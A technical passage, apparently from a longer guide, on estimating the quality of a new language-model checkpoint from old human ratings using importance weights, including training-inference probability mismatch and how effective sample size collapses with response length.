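Developers feed the prompt and the rated response to each checkpoint as one text. A single pass returns the log-probability of every token given the ones before it, so neither checkpoint has to generate anything. Developers then add up the differences between the two checkpoints' log-probabilities and exponentiate the sum to get the ratio.

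The order matters because the probabilities are tiny. A response of 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each has a total probability of about $10^{-222}$, which a 32-bit number can't represent. Both products would round to zero, and the ratio would be zero divided by zero. Purely for numerical stability, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps log ratios between −10 and 10 before exponentiating. That limit is harmless for a single token, but applied to the sum over a long response, it would unintentionally cap the weights at about 22,000.

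Suppose the rated response is "It depends." The model's output has four tokens: the two words, the period, and the marker that ends the response.

| Token | Probability under $\pi_0$ | Probability under $\pi$ | Difference of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.182 |
| depends | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.223 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.182 |
| end marker | 0.80 | 0.32 | −0.916 |

The differences add up to −0.693, so $W = e^{-0.693} = 0.5$. Dividing the two products, 0.024 and 0.048, gives the same answer. The current checkpoint is a little more likely to write these words, but it tends to continue after the full stop. A script that left out the end marker would return 1.25, which would increase the short answer's weight instead of reducing it.

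### Turns that the model did not write

In a conversation or an agent task, the text also contains user messages and tool outputs. Let $a_k$ be the model's $k$-th turn, $h_k$ everything before it, and $u_k$ the reply from the user or tool. The probability of the exchange includes a factor $E(u_k\mid h_k,a_k)$ for each reply. If users and tools respond to the same text in the same way, that factor is the same for both checkpoints and cancels:

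$$W=\prod_k\frac{\pi(a_k\mid h_k)\,E(u_k\mid h_k,a_k)}{\pi_0(a_k\mid h_k)\,E(u_k\mid h_k,a_k)}=\prod_k\frac{\pi(a_k\mid h_k)}{\pi_0(a_k\mid h_k)}.$$

The sum of log differences therefore covers only the tokens that the model wrote, while the others stay in the context. Both checkpoints can also return probabilities for the user's messages, but those only measure how well each checkpoint predicts users. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a reinforcement learning system, describes the necessary bookkeeping, in which the software keeps the whole conversation as one token sequence and masks everything the model did not generate.

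The cancellation fails if the tools have changed. A search engine with a new index may answer an old query differently, and so may a simulated user that runs on an updated language model.

Hidden reasoning counts as the model's own text even if raters never see it, because the visible answer depends on it. If the chat software removes old reasoning from the context before the next turn, the scoring code has to remove it at the same points, so one conversation may need a separate pass for each turn.

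### What an exact denominator requires

The proof that the estimate is unbiased uses the probability with which the earlier checkpoint actually drew the response. That probability depends on the whole policy, which includes the sampling software's settings and the text it adds to the prompt as well as the network's parameters. The software divides the network's raw scores by a temperature and may discard unlikely tokens. It also surrounds the user's text with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a chat template (markers that separate the turns).

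The error from using the wrong temperature grows quickly with the number of tokens. Suppose $\pi_0$ gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and $\pi$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, so the ratios are 1.125 and 0.5. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.941 and 0.059 for $\pi_0$ and 0.988 and 0.012 for $\pi$, so the correct ratios are 1.05 and 0.21. If a team samples at temperature 0.5 but computes the ratios at temperature 1, the average weight for this choice is $0.941\times1.125+0.059\times0.5=1.09$ instead of 1. After 20 such choices, the average weight is 5.4.

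The two checkpoints can have different settings, as long as each is scored with its own. If the current checkpoint runs with a new system prompt, the numerator uses the new prompt and the denominator uses the old one, so $W$ corrects for the changes in both prompt and parameters.

Saving the text of a response is not enough either, because the same text can correspond to several token sequences. A model may write a word as two tokens where the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, would use one. A team that retokenises the saved text then scores a sequence the model never wrote. RadixArk warns that this happens silently in multi-turn work, since parsing a message or rendering the template can change the tokens between turns.

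Some training systems update the model's parameters while responses are still being generated, so one checkpoint may start a response and a later one finish it. The denominator is then the product of each token's probability under the checkpoint that generated it. Log-probabilities recorded during sampling already reflect these changes, but rescoring the response with one saved checkpoint would use the wrong probabilities for some tokens.

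### Responses that a top-p cut-off rules out

A top-p cut-off keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$ and discards the rest. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives the formula for a policy restricted in this way. With $V_p$ for the set of kept tokens and $Z$ for their total probability, it is

$$\pi_0^{\text{top-}p}(y_t\mid h)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(y_t\mid h)/Z & \text{if } y_t\in V_p,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

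A team can fix a missing division by $Z$ later. The zeros are a bigger problem because responses with zero probability never appear in the labelled data.

Suppose $\pi_0$ starts its answers with one of three tokens, with probabilities 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, and the cut-off is 0.95. The first two tokens add up to 0.96, so the third never appears. That third token opens a flattering style of answer, and training has since raised its probability to 0.20. A fifth of the current checkpoint's responses therefore can't occur among the rated ones, however many ratings are collected. The average weight is 0.8 instead of 1, and the correction misses the judge's errors on the flattering answers, as it did with the self-praising ones earlier.

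Even rare exclusions matter in long responses. If the current checkpoint picks a token outside the old cut-off once in 1,000 tokens on average, about 63% of its 1,000-token responses contain at least one such token, and the old labels can represent only the other 37%. Developers can measure this share by running $\pi_0$ over the fresh responses they already have for the proxy average and checking whether each response contains a token outside the old cut-off.

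A cut-off on the current checkpoint causes no bias, because zero is the correct weight for a rated response that $\pi$ can't generate. The cut-off does waste the labels on those responses, and if the old responses came from the full distribution, nearly every long one may contain a token that the new cut-off discards.

It is simplest to sample from both checkpoints at temperature 1 with no cut-off. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) did this throughout *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) did so when comparing probabilities, but measured accuracy at their model's recommended settings, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The same conflict arises with human ratings, because responses from a live product are usually sampled at the product's settings. A team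 that wants reusable labels may therefore have to generate responses specially for rating.

### What to store with each label

A team can't reliably reconstruct most of the following later, so it should save them when it samples the response:

- the token ids of the full context and the response, including the end marker, and a record of which tokens the model wrote
- the log-probability of each of those tokens as the sampling software computed it, in a 32-bit format
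- the temperature, cut-off, length limit and any other sampling settings
- the checkpoint, the version of the sampling software and its number format
- for some models, the internal routing choices described below

The recorded log-probability must come from the distribution that the token was drawn from. Li and colleagues list top-p sampling among the cases where the reported value may come from a different distribution. The 32-bit format matters because coarser formats lose small differences. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so storing a log-probability near −1 can introduce an error of 0.004. For a response of 32,000 tokens, 32-bit log-probabilities take up about 130 kilobytes.

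### Two programs, two probabilities

Even with perfect records, the same checkpoint can give two different probabilities for the same token. Developers usually generate responses with inference software, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with separate training software, such as Megatron or FSDP. If they use the training software to score old responses, the probabilities differ slightly from those the inference software recorded.

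The cause is rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the result depends on the order of the additions, and different programs add in different orders. Even within one program, the order can depend on how many requests it is processing at once. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a model that always picks its most likely token can still continue a text differently depending on which other requests are in the batch.

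Most of these differences are tiny, but a few are large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, in a sentence that begins "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two programs assigned nearly the same probability to most tokens, but at "that", the training software assigned a higher probability to a colon and a line break. During training of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could come close to 1.0. A difference of 1.0 on one token changes the weight of the whole response by a factor of 2.7.

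The differences are larger in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. When two experts are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, and this can change the output considerably. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-30B-A3B to generate answers to 2,048 maths problems in SGLang, then computed the probabilities of the roughly 20 million resulting tokens in Megatron. For 94% of tokens, the router chose a different expert in the two programs in at least one layer. Token ratios above 2 or below one half were about ten times as common as in a model without experts.

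### Separating rounding from training

Scoring the old responses with $\pi_0$ as well as $\pi$ in the training software shows how much of $W$ comes from the software. Let $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\pi_0$ be the probabilities it computes, and $\pi_0$ the recorded ones. Leaving out the contexts, the log ratio splits exactly:

$$\log W=\sum_t\big[\log\hat\pi(y_t)-\log\hat\pi_0(y_t)\big]+\sum_t\big[\log\hat\pi_0(y_t)-\log\pi_0(y_t)\big].$$

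The first sum is the change between checkpoints, and the second is the disagreement between programs. Li and colleagues use this split to track the two separately during training.

Keeping both sums gives an unbiased correction for the current checkpoint as the training software would run it. That qualification probably matters little, because Qi and colleagues ran the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in three number formats and got similar scores on competition maths, for example 62.4%, 63.1% and 62.4% on one benchmark. Keeping both sums also adds noise, because the weights vary even when the checkpoints are identical. In one test of a model against an identical copy, the effective sample size was only 26% of the actual sample size.

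Dropping the second sum removes this noise, but the denominator is no longer the distribution that produced the responses, which can bias the estimate. The bias should be small if the disagreement is unrelated to the residuals and to what training changed. This condition is plausible for rounding errors but not for a forgotten temperature or cut-off.

The size of the disagreement depends heavily on the number format. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle, with responses of at most 377 tokens. When the inference software used BF16, the programs differed by less than 0.001 nats per token. With FP8, a faster 8-bit format, they differed by about 0.02 nats per token, and the total reached 8.9 nats on long responses, which changes $W$ by a factor of more than 7,000. The FP8 difference stayed roughly constant during training. The log ratio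 due to training itself grew by about 0.7 nats per step, so it took around 12 steps to match the rounding error.

The disagreement may be less stable in longer runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems and found that the disagreement rose during training, sharply around step 300, when accuracy collapsed. A learning rate ten times lower kept the disagreement down. The two findings are compatible, since Li and colleagues kept their runs short to avoid collapse. A team should therefore measure the disagreement at each checkpoint it evaluates, not just early in the run.

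### A second moment of 9.2 million

*Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that training and inference software give the same token when both use BF16 and the same parameters. It measures the difference in log-odds, $\varepsilon=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $p$ is the training software's probability for the token and $q$ is the inference software's. On about 12 million tokens per model, the difference exceeded 1 in absolute value for 1.13% of tokens with Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, a mixture-of-experts model, and for 0.028% with Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a model without experts.

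Differences in routing explain only part of this. At 6,000 sampled positions, Yu and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that the two programs gave to the 256 most likely next tokens. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.079 in the model without experts and 0.336 in the model with them. In the latter, the standard deviation was still 0.240 where both programs chose the same experts in all 24 layers. Different choices earlier in the text might explain some of the rest, but these data can't be used to check, because the programs almost never routed all the text before a token identically.

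They then took a checkpoint of the mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning and had both programs score 510,915 tokens of answers to school maths problems, which an earlier snapshot from the same run had generated. The average of $e^{2\varepsilon}$, the second moment of the displacement factor $e^\varepsilon$, was 9.2 million. However, $e^\varepsilon$ is a ratio of odds, while an importance weight is a ratio of probabilities. The two are related by

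$$\frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

so the factor $1-p$ shrinks the displacement when the model is confident. Suppose one program gives a token a probability of 0.999999 and the other gives it 0.999. The odds differ by a factor of about 1,000, and its square is about a million. The probabilities differ by 0.1%, which hardly affects the weight.

The error bound of Yu and colleagues therefore contains the average of $\big((1-p)e^\varepsilon\big)^2$, which was 22.9. This is still large, since the whole bound would be 1 without any correction for the mismatch. The average may also depend on very few tokens. A single token with $(1-p)e^\varepsilon$ near 3,400 would produce an average of 22.9 over half a million tokens, and a sample that missed such a token could have a small average. Training systems often cap token ratios to limit the effect of such tokens. In an uncapped sequence ratio,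 that one token would multiply the weight of its whole response by about 3,400.

### How small errors add up over 5,000 tokens

Ordinary tokens also distort the ratio when there are enough of them. Ma and colleagues estimated the average log ratio per token between the two programs when both used identical parameters. Multiplying it by 5,000 gives the average log ratio for a 5,000-token response, which is about half the average length in their data.

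| Model | Nats per token | Nats over 5,000 tokens | Typical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no experts | 0.00064 | 3.2 | 1/25 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mixture of experts | 0.00154 | 7.7 | 1/2,200 |
| The same with routing replay | 0.00075 | 3.8 | 1/43 |

The typical weight is the exponential of minus the value in the third column. A team would get this weight if it evaluated a checkpoint against itself, with the recorded probabilities in the denominator and the training software's probabilities in the numerator. Every weight should be 1 in that case, because both sets of probabilities come from the same checkpoint.

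Random errors partly cancel over many tokens. For the model without experts, the typical error per token is about 0.036 nats, and independent errors of that size would give a spread of about 2.5 nats over 5,000 tokens, rather than the 180 nats they would total without cancellation. But the average of $W$ must remain 1, and exponentiating exaggerates positive errors more than negative ones, so the average of $\log W$ must be below zero, by about half the variance when the errors are small. This downward drift grows in proportion to length. Most responses end up with weights far below 1, and a few with very large weights keep the average at 1.

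### Reducing the disagreement

More precise arithmetic helps if the team uses it when sampling the responses, because rescoring old BF16 responses in a finer format doesn't change the distribution they were drawn from. FP16 uses 16 bits, like BF16, but has a smaller range of values and eight times the precision. Qi and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of a set of competition maths questions and found that the mismatch over whole sequences was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. They saw no loss of speed with FP16, whereas inference in 32-bit precision was nearly three times slower. Zhang and colleagues report that changing the precision did not prevent collapse in their training runs, but for evaluation the size of the mismatch matters more than whether training collapses.

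Routing replay records which experts handled each token during sampling and forces the same choices during scoring. Ma and colleagues found that it halved the average disagreement, bringing it close to that of the model without experts. *Relax* (2026) reports a reduction of about 38% in log-probability mismatch on the same mixture-of-experts model. However, the records are large, at roughly 60 megabytes for a 32,000-token response in a model with 60 layers and eight experts per token, according to RadixArk.

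Replay makes sense only in the denominator of the importance weight. The current checkpoint would choose its own experts when generating a response, so forcing the old choices on it gives the probability under a model that nobody will run. If the team saved the original log-probabilities, it already has the exact denominator, so replay is mainly useful for checking the scoring software or replacing any log-probabilities that are missing.

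The disagreement disappears if both programs perform the same operations in the same order. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes VeXact, a system that shares its model code with the training software and fixes the order of additions whatever the batch size, so the log-probabilities agree to the last bit. In a training comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the run with ordinary inference software began to deteriorate after step 280 and its validation score fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the VeXact run reached 0.534.

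Fixing the order of additions makes generation somewhat slower, which is a serious drawback when a system must generate millions of training responses. But a labelled set may contain only a few hundred responses, and generating them with slower, exactly reproducible software costs little compared with paying people to rate them.

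## How effective sample size falls with output length

Even when every ratio is exact, a few large weights can decide the whole correction while the other labels count for almost nothing. Effective sample size (ESS) measures how far this has gone. It is the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

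The ESS is $n$ when all $n$ weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest combined. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. When the residuals $r_i$ have variance $\sigma^2$ and are unrelated to the weights, the average $\sum W_i r_i/\sum W_i$ has variance $\sigma^2\sum W_i^2/(\sum W_i)^2$, which is $\sigma^2/\text{ESS}$.

Written with averages instead of sums, the share of labels that survives is

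$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{n}=\frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\frac1n\sum_i W_i^2}\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W^2]},$$

because the average weight tends to 1 as $n$ grows. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, derive it in this way. The share depends only on $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W^2]$, the second moment of the weights.

In the example with plain, padded and wrong answers, the second moment of the weights is $0.6\times0.25+0.3\times4+0.1\times1=1.45$, so 400 labels have an ESS of 276. Comparing the actual variances gave an effective size of 233. The ESS is too high here because it does not account for the residuals, and the padded answers have both the largest weights and the largest errors.

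### Second moments multiply across tokens

Given the text so far, the average token ratio under $\pi_0$ is 1. Its second moment is $1+\chi^2_t$, where $\chi^2_t$ is zero if the two checkpoints have the same next-token probabilities and positive otherwise. If the token ratios are independent, the second moment of their product is the product of their second moments:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W^2]=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1+\chi^2_t\right).$$

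Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*. When the factors are equal, the second moment grows exponentially with length. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call uncorrected sequence weights impractical for that reason in *VESPO*.

In the two-token example used earlier to illustrate temperature, training moved the probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.1, so the second moment of the likelihood ratio is $0.8\times1.125^2+0.2\times0.5^2=1.0625$. One such choice reduces the effective number of labels by 6%. After twenty such choices, the effective number is 30% of the original, and after a hundred it is 0.23%.

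Real token ratios are not independent, since each depends on the text before it. With $W_{1:t}$ for the ratio up to token $t$ and $h_t$ for the preceding text, the exact rule is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[W_{1:t}^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[W_{1:t-1}^2\,(1+\chi^2(h_t))\big].$$

Texts that already have a large weight therefore count most in the average of the next factor. If the checkpoints also differ most on those texts, the second moment grows faster than the simple product.

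Dependence between token ratios can also help, by keeping the second moment from growing with length. In the example with three kinds of answer, training did not change the wording within each kind, so every ratio after the kind is determined equals 1, and the second moment is 1.45 whether the answers have 50 tokens or 5,000. Additional tokens can never lower the second moment. Zhang and colleagues show, without assuming independence, that it rises whenever the checkpoints differ at some later point that $\pi_0$ can reach.

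The KL divergence is easier to work with. It is the average of $\log W$ over the current checkpoint's responses, in nats (natural-log units), and it adds up over tokens exactly, with or without independence:

$$\text{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log W]=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim\pi}\big[\text{KL}_t(h_t)\big],$$

where $\text{KL}_t(h_t)$ compares the two next-token distributions after the text $h_t$. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) includes a proof. A per-token KL multiplied by the length therefore gives the KL of the whole response, provided that the per-token figure is an average over text from the current checkpoint.

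### From nats per token to surviving labels

A rough conversion from KL to ESS follows if $\log W$ has a normal distribution, which is plausible when it is the sum of many small, weakly dependent terms. Let its variance under $\pi_0$ be $s^2$ and its mean $m$. The average weight must be 1, and the average of $e^{\log W}$ for a normal variable is $e^{m+s^2/2}$, so $m=-s^2/2$. The second moment is then

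$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W^2]=e^{2m+2s^2}=e^{s^2}.$$

Moving from $\pi_0$'s responses to $\pi$'s shifts the mean of $\log W$ up by $s^2$, to $+s^2/2$, and this is the KL. Hence $s^2=2\,\text{KL}$ and

$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{n}\approx e^{-2\,\text{KL}}.$$

The table applies this formula to three lengths.

| KL per token (nats) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 98% | 82% | 13.5% |
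| 0.00064 (Qwen3-8B, two programs) | 88% | 28% | 3 in a million |
| 0.001 | 82% | 13.5% | 2 in a billion |
| 0.00154 (Qwen3-30B-A3B, two programs) | 73% | 4.6% | 4 in 100 trillion |
| 0.01 | 13.5% | 2 in a billion | practically none |

The rows with model names show what the disagreement between programs, as Ma and colleagues measured it, could cost before any training has happened.

Training can move a policy much faster. In the Countdown runs of Li and colleagues, it added about 0.7 nats to the log ratio at each step. If that is typical of a response, the formula gives an ESS below 0.1% of the number of labels after five steps, whether one takes the figure as the mean of the log ratio or as its spread. A lower learning rate would spread the decline over more steps. These were small models, but *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ESS also collapsed while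 training a 7-billion-parameter model on responses ten updates old.

By the formula, keeping an ESS of 100 from 400 labels requires the KL of the whole response to be at most 0.69 nats. For a 1,000-token answer, that is about 0.0007 nats per token, roughly the size of the rounding disagreement in Qwen3-8B. For a 10,000-token answer, the limit is about 0.00007 nats per token.

The effective sample size rises quickly as the checkpoints get closer. For small parameter changes, Li and colleagues show that the second moment exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the square of the change. Halving the change therefore cuts the KL to about a quarter. If the KL was 1 nat, the effective sample size rises from 13.5% to 61% of the actual sample size.

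### Where the log-normal formula goes wrong

The formula treats increases and decreases in probability alike, but an increase in a rare token's probability reduces the effective sample size more. In the two-token example, the less likely token became rarer. The KL is 0.037 nats per choice, so the formula predicts that after a hundred choices the effective sample size is 0.065% of the number of labels, but it is actually 0.23%. If training instead moves the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the KL is 0.044 nats per choice, and the formula predicts 0.014% when the actual figure is about 0.003%.

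Li and colleagues give the general version, which uses the mean log ratio over the old responses in place of the KL. In this version, a few tokens with very large ratios push the ESS below the log-normal value. Reinforcement learning often makes once-rare behaviour common, so the table may well overstate the ESS for a checkpoint that has learned a new behaviour.

The mean log ratio over old responses is minus the KL in the other direction, from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$. The two KLs are equal under the log-normal approximation. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) suggests that they were nearly equal in low-KL training runs on 8-billion-parameter models, but would probably separate in longer runs.

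Variation in output length also lowers the effective sample size. Suppose the KL is 0.001 nats per token, and half of the prompts get answers of 100 tokens while the other half get 1,900. The average length is 1,000, for which the table gives 13.5%. But the second moment of the weights is the average of $e^{0.2}$ and $e^{3.8}$, or about 23, so the effective sample size is only 4.4% of the actual one. The long answers account for nearly all of the loss, so a team should check the KL separately by length or type of prompt.

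One limit holds whatever the distribution of the weights. The second moment under $\pi_0$ equals the average weight under $\pi$, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. So

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W^2]=\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[W]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log W]=\text{KL},$$

and for a large sample the surviving share is at most $e^{-\text{KL}}$. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, uses this bound. With a KL of 10 nats, no more than one label in 22,000 survives, however favourably the token ratios depend on each other.

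### How many labels are enough

The second moment measures the variance of the estimate, but an estimator that is nearly always accurate still has a huge variance if it is wildly wrong once in a million samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, therefore used absolute error instead, and found that it takes about $e^{\text{KL}}$ observations to bring the estimate close to the truth.

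Let $\hat C_n$ be the weighted mean residual from $n$ labels, $C$ its true value, and $\|r\|$ the root-mean-square residual under $\pi$. With more than $e^{\text{KL}}$ labels, $n=e^{\text{KL}+t}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat C_n-C|\le\|r\|\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P_\pi(\log W>\text{KL}+t/2)}\right).$$

With fewer, $n=e^{\text{KL}-t}$, the average weight $\bar W_n$ is unlikely to be close to 1, where it should be. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

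$$P(\bar W_n\ge1-\delta)\le e^{-t/2}+\frac{P_\pi(\log W\le\text{KL}-t/2)}{1-\delta}.$$

Both tail probabilities are small if $\log W$ varies little around its mean, relative to $t$, across the current checkpoint's responses. In long outputs, the mean typically grows in proportion to length and the spread only with the square root of length, so the threshold becomes relatively sharper. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result for the version of the estimator that divides by the sum of the weights.

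The threshold arises because a typical response from the current checkpoint has a weight near $e^{\text{KL}}$, meaning the earlier checkpoint is about $e^{\text{KL}}$ times less likely to write it. If nearly all of the current checkpoint's responses are like this, the earlier one produces such a response about once in $e^{\text{KL}}$ attempts. With far fewer labels than that, the sample probably contains none of the responses that the evaluation is about.

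At a KL of 5 nats, $e^{\text{KL}}$ is 148, while the log-normal second moment is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The difference comes from rare responses with very large weights. Half of the second moment comes from weights above $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million, but only one in 1,300 of the current checkpoint's own responses has a weight that large. Leaving those responses out would barely change the mean residual, but their squared weights greatly increase the variance. Measured by variance, 22,000 labels would have an ESS of about 1.

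The figure of 148 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and at this KL it is too low. Half of the current checkpoint's responses have weights above 148, but only about one in 1,300 of the old checkpoint's responses does. Among 148 old responses, the largest weight is typically about 25. A team would need thousands of labels before the sample represented most of what the current checkpoint writes. Even with 3.3 million labels, the theorem only limits the average error to a little over half of $\|r\|$, though Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds.

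Sanz-Alonso and Wang appear to disagree, since they prove that the required number grows like the second moment itself. Their proof assumes that, among responses from $\pi$, the standard deviation of the weights is smaller than their mean. For log-normal weights this is true only below a KL of about 0.35 nats, so for long outputs the milder count is the relevant one. (In some problems the choice makes little difference. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, found that both criteria gave the same growth rates when simulating rare events.)

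Even the smaller estimate of the number of labels needed, $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, is impractical for many evaluations. At 0.001 nats per token, a 10,000-token response has a KL of 10 nats, so the estimate is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 labels. A team is likely to have only a few hundred.

### What a collapsed sample looks like

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a coin-toss example that can model a 100-token response with two options per token. The earlier checkpoint picks "heads" with probability 0.5 and the current one with probability 0.7. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so $e^{\text{KL}}$ is about 3,700, and the second moment of the likelihood ratio is $1.16^{100}$, or about 2.8 million.

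A typical response from the earlier checkpoint has 50 heads and a weight of 0.00016. A typical response from the current checkpoint has 70 heads and a weight of about 3,700, but the earlier checkpoint produces 70 or more heads only once in 25,000 attempts, so a set of 400 labels will almost certainly contain no such response. Nearly all the weights in that set are close to zero, and their average is well below 1. The few that are not negligible belong to responses with perhaps 60 to 65 heads, which are still unusual for the current checkpoint. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) notes that sequence ratios on long agent tasks can also span several orders of magnitude.

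When the weights are near zero, so is the correction, and the estimate falls back on the proxy average. Xiang and colleagues make this precise in their Proposition 2. If no residual is larger than $R$ in absolute value, then

$$\left|\frac1n\sum_i W_i r_i\right|\le R\,\bar W_n.$$

Suppose the average weight is at most $a$ and the proxy average is off by at least $b$. The correction can then remove at most $Ra$ of the error, so the estimate is still off by at least $b-Ra$. If each condition holds with probability at least $1-d$, this lower bound on the error holds with probability at least $1-2d$.

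The estimator remains unbiased, so rare samples with very large weights must offset the rest. If the average weight is below 0.01 in 99% of samples, it must average at least 99 in the remaining 1%, because the overall average is 1. In the earlier example, the proxy average is 0.71 and the correct adjustment is −0.19. If the weights collapsed to this extent, almost every sample would give an estimate of about 0.71. In the occasional sample with an enormous weight, the correction would be around −19 and the estimated quality about −18, on a scale from 0 to 1. Capping the weights prevents these absurd estimates but doesn't add the missing responses to the sample.

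For residuals between positive limits $c$ and $R$, Xiang and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound on the variance of the correction:

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac1n\sum_i W_i r_i\right)\ge\frac{c^2(1-a)^2}{d}-R^2.$$

The rarer the samples that contain a huge weight, the smaller $d$ is and the larger the variance must be.

Their simulation shows both stages. Each "response" is a list of five numbers, and the new policy shifts the list by a chosen distance in one direction. They used 1,000 labels and repeated each setting 200 times. If we ignore a slight truncation of the distributions, the KL is twice the square of the shift, so the results can be compared with the theorem.

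| Shift | KL (nats) | $e^{\text{KL}}$ | Error of proxy alone | Error of unweighted PPI | Error of weighted PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 3,000 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 18 | 66 million | 8.0 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 32 | 79 trillion | 9.9 | 7.9 | 9.9 |

Weighting works well at a shift of 1, where 1,000 labels are far more than $e^{\text{KL}}$. At a shift of 2, 1,000 labels are too few, and the weighted estimate is worse on average than the uncorrected proxy. Its errors also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 16, because some samples include a huge weight.

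At a shift of 4, that standard deviation is only 0.02. The average weight was below 0.0006 in 95% of the samples, so the correction was almost zero and the estimate kept the proxy's error. Judging the method by the variation between samples would wrongly suggest that it had improved. Unweighted PPI is biased at every shift, but it removes about 2 units of the error, so it does better than the theoretically correct weights from a shift of 2 onwards.

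### Why the sample overstates its own ESS

The ESS computed from a collapsed sample often looks poor but not hopeless. The formula never returns less than 1, but the true value, $n/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W^2]$, can be far smaller. With 400 labels and a KL of 5 nats, the true value is 0.02. The value computed from the labels is at least 1 and usually several, because the sample is missing the weights that dominate the second moment.

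More simulation does not easily solve this. Sanz-Alonso compares two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 3.5, whose weights are exactly log-normal with a KL of 6.1 nats. With 100 million simulated draws, the second-moment criterion gave a necessary sample size of roughly 10,000, while the closed formula gives about 170,000. This is probably because half of the second moment comes from draws above 7, which occur about once in 800 billion draws. The same paper proposes an alternative ESS based on the KL between the normalised weights and equal weights. It is less sensitive to single large weights, but it also uses only the weights in the sample.

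An estimated variance has the same weakness. In the coin example, Chatterjee and Diaconis drew up to a million samples and found that the estimated standard error stayed fairly small even when the estimate was wrong. They also prove that, with high probability, the estimated variance falls below any chosen tolerance at some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however far apart the two distributions are. That sample size is far too large to reach in practice, so the result is only theoretical. They have no such proof for self-normalised measures like the ESS.

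Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples and trusting the estimate only if this average is small, for example below 0.01. Weights require no human ratings, so a team can repeat the check on extra responses from $\pi_0$ without collecting more labels. The check detects the collapse in the coin example, but Chatterjee and Diaconis also construct a case where it fails. In a language-model version of that case, suppose the current checkpoint gives half of its probability to one response that the earlier checkpoint writes once in a million attempts, and divides the other half among all other responses in proportion to their probabilities under the earlier checkpoint. A typical sample doesn't include the rare response, so every weight in it is about 0.5. The largest share is then as small as it can be, and the ESS equals the full number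 of labels. The only warning sign is that the average weight is about 0.5 instead of 1.

Language models allow a better check, which is to estimate the KL directly. Chatterjee and Diaconis regard the KL as hard to determine in practice, but a team that already has fresh responses for the proxy average can compute $\log W$ for each of them with both checkpoints and take the mean. This estimate is unbiased and uses no importance weights. In the case just described, half of the fresh responses would have a weight of about 500,000, so the problem would be obvious. With 10,000 fresh responses and a KL of 5 nats, the standard error is about 0.03 if the log ratios are roughly normal. The team can therefore find out whether its old labels are still usable before it computes any weighted residuals.

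## Capping and flattening the weights

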